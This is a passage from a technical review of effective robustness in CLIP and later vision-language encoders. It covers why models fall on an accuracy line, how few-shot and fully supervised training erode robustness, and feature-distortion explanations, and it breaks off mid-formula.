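Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They tested a trained CLIP model with more than a hundred ways of writing the category captions, including some with random words around the category name. Some captions raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy a lot. They also plotted mixtures of the model with a random classifier, which showed the same gain, and concluded that the wording of the captions was not a source of CLIP's robustness.

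A one-shot classifier with 38% accuracy on ImageNet could thus have a ρ of +4 without any useful robustness. Low accuracy does not always raise ρ, since networks trained from random weights on a fraction of ImageNet stay close to the line. A few-shot classifier built on CLIP might resemble either case, so the mixture with random guesses is a useful second baseline for it. If the classifier's ρ is no higher than that of a mixture with the same ID accuracy, it is weak evidence of robustness.

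The baseline is less certain for low-accuracy models. The least accurate standard model in Taori and colleagues' table is AlexNet, at 56.5%, so evaluating a model below that means extending the line beyond its data. Andreassen and colleagues fitted their line to Recht and colleagues' models, the least accurate of which scores about 21%.

### Why models fall on a line

Mania and Sra attribute the common line to the similarity of different models' mistakes. The definition of accuracy alone does not guarantee such a line. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. The test images then form layers. All three models classify 60% of the images correctly, only the two better models classify a further 10% correctly, and only the best model classifies another 10% correctly. Each model's accuracy is the sum of the layers it classifies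 correctly.

On a new test set, the layers have different sizes. If the second and third layers grow or shrink by similar factors, the three models stay close to a line. In an extreme case, the first layer could shrink to 50% of the test set, the second grow to 40% and the third shrink to zero. The models' accuracies would then be 50%, 90% and 90%, which are far from a line.

The explanation therefore needs two conditions, which Mania and Sra checked on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The first concerns the dominance probability of a pair of models, which is the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. It is zero for perfectly layered models. If models with 60% and 70% accuracy made their mistakes independently, it would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. Among the 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs.

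The second condition limits how much the layers change. Consider any group of images defined by which of three models are right, such as "the first is wrong and the others are right". Its share on ImageNetV2 was between 0.69 and 1.38 times its share on ImageNet, give or take less than one point. For perfectly layered models with ID accuracies μ₁ < μ₂ < μ₃, the OOD accuracy of the middle model then lies within

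(δ₁ + δ₂) · (μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁) / (μ₃ − μ₁)

of the line through the other two, plus a small allowance. Here δ₁ = 0.31 and δ₂ = 0.38 are the largest relative decrease and increase of a group. For accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the limit is 5.5 points with the allowance. Mania and Sra also constructed three models with independent mistakes that satisfy the second condition but miss the line by 16.3 points, so closeness of the test sets is not enough.

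These limits allow more scatter than there is in the real data, where every model lies within 1 point of the probit line. The theory explains why models fall roughly along a line better than why they fall so close to it. Mania and Sra acknowledge that they do not know why models make similar mistakes.

A model with a high ρ must violate one of the conditions. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP's mistakes differ from those of earlier models, and Andreassen and colleagues confirmed this. Zero-shot CLIP has higher dominance probabilities on ImageNet than the models in their testbed, and it correctly classifies about 8% of the images that every testbed model gets wrong. The second condition still held. The linear probe on CLIP also has unusually high dominance probabilities but a ρ near zero, so making different mistakes allows a model to have a high ρ but doesn't guarantee it.

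Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, offer another explanation, which also accounts for the transformed axes. They imagine two categories whose pictures are points in a space with d dimensions. The points scatter normally, with spread σ, around a centre μ for one category and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the ID accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

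where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the centre by a and the spread by s, and it also moves the centre a distance c in a random direction Δ. The OOD accuracy is

Φ( (a θ·μ + c θ·Δ) / (s σ‖θ‖) )

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any fixed θ, so the Δ term is close to zero. Every linear classifier then satisfies Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (a/s) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy), where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. After this transformation, the classifiers lie approximately on one line, regardless of how well they were trained.

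The model also allows a classifier to rise above the line if its pre-training data contain information about Δ, because its weights are then no longer independent of the shift. This may be what happens when CLIP learns from web pictures that resemble the new test sets. The linear fit can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the data's spread as well as its size. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the fit had an r² of only 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the pictures, r² rose to 0.93.

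The model is still a large simplification. It predicts 50% OOD accuracy for a classifier with 50% ID accuracy, because 50% is chance level with two categories. The ImageNetV2 line predicts 38% for the same classifier.

### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues looked for lines in other tasks, using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. Old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same lines as neural networks. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images only moved the network along the line. The table gives some of their fits on the probit scale.

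| ID data | OOD data | r² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with ImageNet pictures in the same categories | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam), pre-trained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

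The wildlife photographs have two rows because models pre-trained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. A pre-trained model can therefore have a high ρ relative to one group and zero relative to the other. ρ depends on which models count as ordinary and on the choice of ID test set.

The baseline models show no usable line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. The OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on them. Subtracting a baseline from such scattered results would give each model a number with little meaning. The baseline models should therefore be plotted before ρ is calculated.

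### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

On some datasets, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten seeds each. For nearly all of the ten networks, more passes led to slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences were small, but the pattern became obvious when they used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

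Such a reversal can happen when a cue helps classification on one test set and hurts it on the other. If cows stand on grass in the ID pictures and on sand in the OOD pictures, relying on grass raises a classifier's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these cases because of the models those studies sampled. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the inverse pattern disappeared. This matters for few-shot classifiers because a retrained last layer on a frozen network is a linear probe. A baseline fitted to many finished models does not show what happens within one network as its last layer learns from labels.

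Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can cause the reversal. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were correlated, and corrupted each training label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy was correlated with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels.

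To memorise a wrong label, a network must use details unrelated to the category. Relying on those details does little harm until a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the lower bound on a linear classifier's OOD error grows with the number of irrelevant features it uses and its sensitivity to them. ImageNet is much cleaner than their noisy training set, so this result does not undermine the ImageNetV2 baseline. It is a greater concern for datasets with labels collected automatically from the web.

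A close linear fit between in-distribution and OOD accuracy can hide groups of images that don't follow the trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common OOD test sets for groups of related images on which the two accuracies are not positively related, and found them. Because their method looks for such failures, the groups are not a fair sample of each test set, but they do show that a single ρ can average over groups of images on which a model behaves very differently.

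Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that models' accuracies fall on a line in many benchmarks because the shifts do not turn helpful cues into harmful ones. This agrees with Mania and Sra's theory, in which the line depends on the two test sets being close. Effective robustness is thus easiest to measure under mild shifts such as ImageNetV2. A high value under a mild shift is little evidence that a model would cope with a shift that makes its usual cues misleading.

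## How does the advantage change as labelled examples are added?

Radford and colleagues froze the image encoder of their best CLIP model and fitted logistic regression classifiers to its features. They doubled the number of labelled examples per ImageNet category from 1 to 128, then used the whole training set. For each classifier, they compared average accuracy on the seven natural shifts with average accuracy on the matching ImageNet categories. The few-shot classifiers were above the baseline line, but the margin shrank as more labels raised their ImageNet accuracy. It was mostly gone when the classifier was fitted to the whole training set.

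The 16-shot probe is the most informative point on this curve because it matches the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ImageNet but is less accurate under distribution shift. The two classifiers use the same encoder, so neither the encoder nor ID accuracy can explain the difference. The comparison also does not depend on where the baseline is drawn.

The curve breaks between zero labels and one because the probes ignore the category names and could only guess at random without labels. Moving from zero-shot to one-shot therefore changes the method as well as the number of labels. Radford and colleagues note that, among the probes, using fewer labels raises effective robustness but lowers relative robustness.

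The number 16 is specific to ImageNet. Across the datasets that Radford and colleagues examined, a probe needed from less than one to an estimated 184 labelled examples per class to match the zero-shot classifier, with a median of 5.4.

### How much robustness is left at 16 labels per class

Radford and colleagues plot the few-shot results without giving exact numbers. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) gives exact scores for 16-shot probes on four smaller CLIP models, and *Distribution-Aware Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) repeats the test for one of them. Two of the encoders are ResNets, and the other two, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, are vision transformers that cut each picture into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. The table shows how many points the 16-shot probe gains or loses compared with the zero-shot classifier on the same encoder. The last column applies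 the ImageNetV2 baseline line from the previous section to these scores.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNetV2, zero-shot → 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −2.3 | −5.4 | −14.3 | −8.9 | −21.1 | 6.0 → 2.7 |
| ResNet-101 | −1.9 | −4.8 | −11.9 | −8.6 | −17.2 | 6.1 → 3.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | −2.5 | −5.1 | −12.8 | −9.9 | −18.8 | 5.7 → 3.0 |
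| ViT-B/16 | −0.9 | −4.6 | −11.4 | −12.1 | −15.5 | 7.0 → 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16, repeat | +0.7 | −3.7 | −10.1 | −11.6 | −13.9 | 7.1 → 2.7 |

The repeat is the clearest case. Its probe is slightly better than the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but worse on all four shifted sets. The losses are smallest on ImageNetV2, which resembles ImageNet most, and largest on ImageNet-R in every row.

On ImageNetV2, the 16-shot probes keep about half of the zero-shot classifier's effective robustness. Even this is doubtful, because random guessing can produce a similar ρ. If random guesses replaced enough of the answers of an ordinary classifier with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet to lower its accuracy to that of each probe, its ρ would be 3.8, 3.5, 3.5, 2.6 and 2.3 points, in the order of the table. The first three probes have a lower ρ than this classifier, and the other two exceed it by less than one point.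 The zero-shot classifiers exceed it by at least two points in every row.

ImageNet-R gives better evidence that few-shot probes are robust. The probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 34.9% there, close to the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, even though the probe is about 20 points less accurate on ImageNet. Diluting the ImageNet-trained network until it matched the probe's ImageNet accuracy would lower its ImageNet-R score to about 27%. On ImageNet-A, the probe scores 12.7% and ordinary models with similar ImageNet accuracy score close to 0.5%, though the way ImageNet-A was filtered may exaggerate the difference. So CLIP's pre-training still helps with 16 labels per class, but mostly on pictures that look unlike ImageNet's.

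### What full supervision changes on each test set

Training the probe on all of ImageNet's labels raised the best CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Radford and colleagues equate the ImageNet gain with roughly three years of progress in the field.

In Radford and colleagues' detailed table of scores for individual test sets, the zero-shot classifier uses category names fitted to each test set, while the probe can only choose among ImageNet's categories. Part of the gap between their scores therefore comes from the names. Radford and colleagues also report the changes in score when both classifiers use ImageNet's categories, which is the fairer comparison. For the two video sets, the table below averages the pm-0 and pm-10 scores.

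| Test set | Zero-shot, fitted names | Full probe | Difference | Difference with ImageNet's categories for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 66.2% | −6.1 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 | −4.7 |
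| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 92.3% | 83.2% | −9.1 | not significant |
| YTBB-Robust | 91.9% | 65.9% | −26.0 | not significant |

The average loss over the seven shifted sets is 6.4 points in the fourth column and about one point in the last column, if the two video sets count as unchanged in the latter. Subtracting the published scores without noticing the names would overstate the loss from ImageNet training about sixfold, mainly because YTBB-Robust has poorly matched categories.

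The one-point average loss also depends on which test sets are included. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 and did not rise significantly on any other set. Without ImageNetV2, the average loss would be about 2.2 points. Because ImageNetV2 was collected using ImageNet's procedure, Radford and colleagues infer from this pattern that the gains from supervised training are concentrated closely around the ImageNet distribution.

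How much of the advantage remains also depends on the test set. The fully supervised probe has a ρ of about zero on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R it scores 84.2%, whereas the best model without extra training data in Taori and colleagues' testbed scored 57.8%, and that model was already 7.5 points above the baseline line. The probe is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, but still far more accurate than a network trained on ImageNet alone.

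CLIP's probe also does well compared with the strongest earlier models that had extra data. One of these, an EfficientNet that learned from 300 million additional images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet and averages 72.4% on the seven shifted sets. CLIP's probe averages 72.6% on those sets, though it scores 2.9 points lower on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having similar effective robustness.

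### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

Radford and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning behaves like the linear probe. For the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning on all of ImageNet:

| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 50.1% | 77.6% | +6.4 |
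| Fine-tuned on all labels | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 36.6% | 65.6% | +0.2 |

Every change is in the same direction as for the probe on the larger CLIP model, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 again ends close to zero. The losses on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are much larger here, at 13.5 and 12.0 points. Some of the difference may come from the encoder's size, so these numbers alone do not prove that fine-tuning does more harm than a probe.

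On ImageNet-A, the two 16-shot probes on the same ViT-B/16 encoder score about 36%, as low as the model fine-tuned on 80 times as many labels. They score 35% to 36% on ImageNet-Sketch and 58% to 60% on ImageNet-R, both well below the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on shifted images thus drops when a classifier built from a few examples replaces the one built from class names, then partly recovers as labels increase to 1,280 per class. Effective robustness keeps falling during the recovery because ImageNet accuracy rises faster. The comparison mixes probes with fine-tuning, but it agrees with what Radford and colleagues found for probes alone.

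### Few labels without pre-training

Earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues suggest that training on few ImageNet labels does not by itself explain the robustness in CLIP's curve. Taori and colleagues trained networks without CLIP's pre-training on random subsets containing 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of ImageNet's training images (about 640 to 40 images per class). Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the baseline line.

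They then reduced the number of categories instead, training networks on 500, 250 and 125 of the 1,000 categories and testing each network on the 125 categories common to all three sets. Accuracy changed again, but effective robustness did not.

ρ is large only when a model learned mostly from data other than ImageNet and has had few or no ImageNet labels. Pre-training on a large dataset does not produce a large ρ if the model then learns from all of ImageNet's labels. On ImageNetV2, a network pre-trained on a billion Instagram pictures had a ρ of 1.5 and a ResNet-101 pre-trained on Google's 300 million labelled images had −0.2, both far below the values for CLIP's zero-shot classifiers.

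This conclusion has two gaps. First, Taori and colleagues report the experiment only for ImageNetV2, and their smallest subset had 40 images per class, which overlaps only with the upper end of Radford and colleagues' few-shot range. Second, the pre-trained models in Taori and colleagues' testbed had no zero-shot or few-shot versions to compare with. Radford and colleagues note that developers usually released such models only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet, and encouraged developers to also test them before fine-tuning. Without such tests, we cannot tell whether the Instagram model was once as robust as CLIP and lost that robustness during fine-tuning, or never had it.

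### A larger comparison of zero-shot and fine-tuned models

Results for one CLIP model may not hold for others. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet models. The CLIP models' training sets ranged from 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs.

Tu and colleagues used ImageNet-X instead of the seven shifted test sets. ImageNet-X labels the ImageNet validation images with what is unusual about each picture, such as the object's pose, its size or the background. For each of ten such factors, they plotted models' accuracy on the affected pictures against their accuracy on all of ImageNet-X and looked for models above the common trend. This resembles the effective robustness calculation, with a group of unusual ImageNet pictures in place of the OOD test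 set.

Zero-shot CLIP models were more robust than the other models on six of the ten factors:

- objects that are larger than usual
- objects that are smaller than usual
- unusual colour
- unusual shape
- unusual texture
- an unusual subcategory of the object

They were less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about equal on backgrounds. CLIP does well on ObjectNet despite this weakness with poses, but ObjectNet mixes rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints, so a good score doesn't show that a model copes with each of them.

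The effect of fine-tuning on robustness varied by factor. Fine-tuned CLIP models did better than zero-shot ones on unusual patterns and partly visible objects, but worse on unusual textures and larger objects. Compared with models pre-trained on other large datasets, the fine-tuned CLIP models had an additional advantage only on subcategory, shape and pattern.

The ImageNet-X results are weaker evidence about distribution shift than the results on the seven test sets. Every picture in ImageNet-X comes from the ImageNet validation set, so a model fine-tuned on ImageNet has trained on pictures from the same source. Fine-tuning would probably do less harm here than on sketches or phone photographs. Most of the fine-tuned models had learned from all of ImageNet's labels, so the comparison is mainly between models that used none of the labels and models that used all of them, with little in between.

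Tu and colleagues found a more uniform change in how much the models rely on shape or texture. They used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and measured shape bias, the share of a model's correct answers that follow the shape. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered shape bias from 0.575 to 0.401 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and from 0.473 to 0.345 for ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning the same encoders on the same images with CLIP's original image-text loss left it nearly unchanged, at 0.561 and 0.448. Two methods that adapt only a small part of the model also kept it within 0.03 of the zero-shot value. The shift towards texture therefore depends on how a CLIP model is fine-tuned as well as on ImageNet's pictures.

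Image resolution during fine-tuning also matters. In seven pairs of models, the model fine-tuned on larger images had a lower shape bias and did worse on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, though its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was equal or higher.

Fine-tuning also affected calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models were more accurate but had larger calibration errors on all the test sets they used to measure calibration, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Someone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to check by hand would lose some of the benefit of the higher accuracy.

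### Zero-shot and fully supervised scores of current models

CLIP's scores date from 2021. The newer encoders SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder also learn by matching images with text, and are still in wide use. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports 85.0% on ImageNet for its largest zero-shot model, almost 9 points more than the best CLIP model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders paired with language models, and SigLIP 2 encoders take the top nine places.

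Comparing zero-shot and fully supervised versions of these encoders on the shifted sets requires combining two papers, because no single table has both. *Perception Encoder* reports zero-shot scores, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports scores for linear probes trained on all of ImageNet. The DINOv3 model is a self-supervised encoder and has only a probe score here, because a zero-shot classifier needs a matching text encoder. EVA-CLIP is a CLIP-style model with about 18 billion weights.

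| Encoder and classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G, zero-shot | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% | +4.4 |
| Perception Encoder G, full probe | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 71.9% | +0.3 |
| SigLIP 2 g, zero-shot | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% | +4.6 |
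| SigLIP 2 g, full probe | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | +0.6 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B, zero-shot | 83.9% | 78.2% | 83.6% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 74.3% | +4.4 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B, full probe | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.6% | 85.2% | 64.0% | +0.1 |
| DINOv3 7B, full probe | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 71.3% | +1.4 |

All three image-text encoders show the same pattern as CLIP. The full probe gains accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but loses it on the other four sets. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 falls from more than 4 points to less than 1. Values of ρ above 83% ImageNet accuracy are approximate because none of the models used to fit the baseline exceeded that accuracy.

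Training on ImageNet's labels also seems to be a worse trade-off than it was for CLIP. It adds only about 4 points on ImageNet, compared with 9.2 for CLIP, and lowers accuracy by between 3.6 and 11.7 points on each of the four sets where accuracy falls. Some of the 4 points may not reflect better recognition. From SigLIP 2's zero-shot classifier to its full probe, accuracy rises by 4.1 points on the original ImageNet labels but by only 2.0 points, from 88.5% to 90.5%, on ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same validation images. This supports the suspicion that a trained classifier partly learns the annotators' habits.

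The exact size of each loss is less certain than its direction, because the two papers ran their tests separately and did not always use the same image size. Both tested Perception Encoder on images 448 pixels wide, but SigLIP 2 was tested on 384-pixel images for zero-shot and 512-pixel images for the probe. The larger images are unlikely to explain SigLIP 2's losses, because a slightly smaller SigLIP 2 model gained 0.4 points on ObjectNet from the same increase. Image size is harder to rule out as a cause for EVA-CLIP, because an encoder can do worse at a size it was not trained on. EVA-CLIP was tested on 336-pixel images for zero-shot and 448-pixel images for the probe.

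The ObjectNet column is the least comparable. *Perception Encoder* tests zero-shot models only on the ObjectNet categories that also occur in ImageNet. CLIP's results showed that the choice of category names and the number of permitted answers can both affect the score. Part of a zero-shot lead of 8 to 12 points could therefore be due to the test procedure.

The table also gives little evidence of how robust the full probes are outside ImageNetV2, because there is no baseline for the other sets at such high ImageNet accuracy. Comparing the probes with each other is safer, since *DINOv3* tested them all in the same way. The DINOv2 probe scores 87.3% on ImageNet, 1.1 points less than the DINOv3 probe, but is 10.0 points behind on ImageNet-R and 12.6 points behind on ObjectNet. Both probes used all of ImageNet's labels, so full supervision does not remove the differences between encoders, even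 if it brings all of them close to the baseline on ImageNetV2.

Some recent "zero-shot" models have also had indirect help from ImageNet's labels. *SigLIP 2* notes that DFN, another CLIP-style model, was trained on data selected with a network fine-tuned on ImageNet. DFN's scores slightly resemble those of a model with some supervised training. Its ViT-L/14 version beats the same-sized MetaCLIP model by 3.0 points on ImageNet and 3.1 on ImageNetV2, but by only 0.2 on ObjectNet. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint. *Perception Encoder* raises a similar concern about models trained on JFT-3B, a private Google dataset that it describes as "likely tuned for ImageNet".

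For the middle of the curve, the published scores of these encoders cover only ImageNet itself. *SigLIP 2* reports 10-shot accuracy next to zero-shot accuracy:

| SigLIP 2 encoder | Image width in pixels | Zero-shot | 10-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 256 | 74.0% | 66.6% | −7.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 256 | 79.1% | 73.1% | −6.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 256 | 82.5% | 78.8% | −3.7 |
| ViT-g/16 | 256 | 84.5% | 82.1% | −2.4 |

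With ten labelled examples per class, few-shot classifiers are still less accurate than zero-shot classifiers built from the category names, as was true for CLIP, but the gap is smaller for larger encoders. CLIP's largest losses on shifted images had already occurred at 16 labels per class. *SigLIP 2* does not give 10-shot scores for ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so we cannot tell from these tables whether a stronger encoder avoids those losses.

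## Why does training on labelled examples reduce effective robustness?

There are four main explanations. The classifier may learn cues that help only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning may distort the features that pre-training produced. The model may lose skills it learned in pre-training. A few-shot probe also discards the classifier that CLIP's text encoder builds from the category names. More than one explanation can be true, because linear probes and fine-tuning change different parts of a model.

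### Effective robustness during training

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness (ρ) after every pass through the training data. Most of their ImageNet results come from Big Transfer (BiT) models, large ResNets pre-trained on JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. Each model started with a new last layer and a ρ close to zero. ρ then rose to a peak and declined. By the end of training, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. While ρ fell, accuracy kept rising on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but ImageNetV2 accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicts. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

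The pattern was the same for six smaller networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50-sized models, that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1, a replication of the CIFAR-10 test set. Changing the learning rate made little difference.

Andreassen and colleagues call all of this fine-tuning, but they trained only the last layer of the pre-trained BiT models, so those models were linear probes stopped at different times. For the six smaller networks, ρ followed about the same curve whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. A complete explanation of the decline must therefore apply even when the features don't change.

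The rise in ρ before the peak is partly an artifact, because the highest possible ρ depends on a model's ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, this limit is 5.4 points at 20% ImageNet accuracy, 12.9 at 60% and 7.7 at 90%. When Andreassen and colleagues divided each model's ρ by the limit, the peak disappeared and the ratio mostly fell throughout training. The peak therefore doesn't show when the model is most robust, although the decline is real.

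Larger networks and more pre-training data generally gave higher peaks. On CIFAR-10.1, the peak grew with JFT dataset size up to about 32 million images and then levelled off, possibly because every model had the same number of pre-training steps. More varied data usually helped too. Training on a narrower dataset can reduce robustness even on a later task. For example, models pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection of about 21,000 categories lost about one point of peak ρ if they also trained on the standard 1,000 categories before moving to CIFAR-10.

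The choice of labelled examples also affects effective robustness (ρ). Andreassen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 hardest, the 5,000 easiest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The hardest images gave the highest ρ, but lower final accuracy than random ones. Hard images may give higher ρ because they are more varied or because they look more like those in CIFAR-10.1. Training on all the images at first and gradually removing the easy ones did not preserve ρ at high accuracy.

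Andreassen and colleagues tested one BiT model without training it on ImageNet. They used a map from JFT's categories to ImageNet's to convert the model's existing scores into ImageNet predictions. The model was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best zero-shot CLIP model, but its ρ was as high. It had no text encoder and had learned from ordinary labels, so a high ρ before ImageNet training is not unique to CLIP.

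The BiT model's mistakes also changed as it trained. At its peak, the model had unusually high dominance probabilities with ordinary ImageNet models, meaning its mistakes differed from theirs. 4.8% of the ImageNet validation images were misclassified by every ordinary model. The BiT model got 10% of these right, 237 images from 198 categories. Andreassen and colleagues inspected all 237 and saw no pattern.

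By the end of training, the BiT model had dominance probabilities similar to those of ordinary models. Training on ImageNet's labels had made its mistakes more like theirs, which fits Mania and Sra's theory that shared mistakes keep models on the baseline. The fully supervised probe on CLIP is an exception because it lost its effective robustness even though its mistakes remained unusual.

### Cues that help only on ImageNet

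Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, because it has not trained on ImageNet. A model that learns from ImageNet's labels can exploit these patterns. They added that zero-shot models can still rely on misleading patterns that the pre-training data share with the test set.

A small example shows how this can happen with frozen features. Suppose there are two categories and two independent features. Each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one category and −1 for the other. A classifier that uses only the first feature is Φ(1) = 84.1% accurate, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training on enough labels gives both features equal weight and raises accuracy to Φ(√2) = 92.1%. Suppose that in the shifted pictures the second feature averages zero for both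 categories. The trained classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, while the one-feature classifier still gets 84.1%. Changing only the weights has therefore raised accuracy by 8 points on the original pictures and lowered it by 8 on the shifted ones.

This explanation applies to both linear probes and fine-tuning. It also fits CLIP's results on individual test sets, where full supervision helped on ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet, but not on the others. If training also improves the weights on useful features, OOD accuracy can keep rising while ρ falls, as it did for the BiT models.

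*Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* (2023) adds evidence from datasets with several styles of image. A classifier fitted to CLIP's image features from some styles misclassified pictures in an unseen style, but one fitted to features from that style did considerably better than zero-shot CLIP. The features therefore contained the necessary information, but the first classifier had weighted them badly for the new style.

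None of these studies has identified the cues, which weakens this explanation. Radford and colleagues could not say confidently whether the 9.2-point gain on ImageNet came mainly from misleading correlations. Some of the gain could come from learning the annotators' labelling habits, which are also specific to ImageNet but are not visual cues.

### Distorted features

Fine-tuning can do further damage because it changes the features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this in a network with two linear layers. The first layer, a matrix B, turns an input x into features. The second, a list of weights v, turns the features into the answer vᵀBx. Training reduces the squared difference from the correct answer y, so each training example changes B by an amount proportional to

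(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

If an input u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, so training never changes the features Bu. Training does change the features of the training inputs and fits v to those changed features, so the new v no longer suits the old features of u.

The effect appears even with two input numbers and one feature. Let the correct answer and the pre-trained feature both be x₁ + x₂, so that the ideal v is 1. Let v start at 0, and let x₂ be 0 in all the training data. A linear probe raises v to 1 and is correct on every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps changes both v and the feature's weight on x₁, and stops when their product is 1, at v = 0.786 and a weight of 1.272. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, so the network outputs 0.786 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1), even though it is correct on all the training data.

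For the general case, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower limit on the OOD error:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

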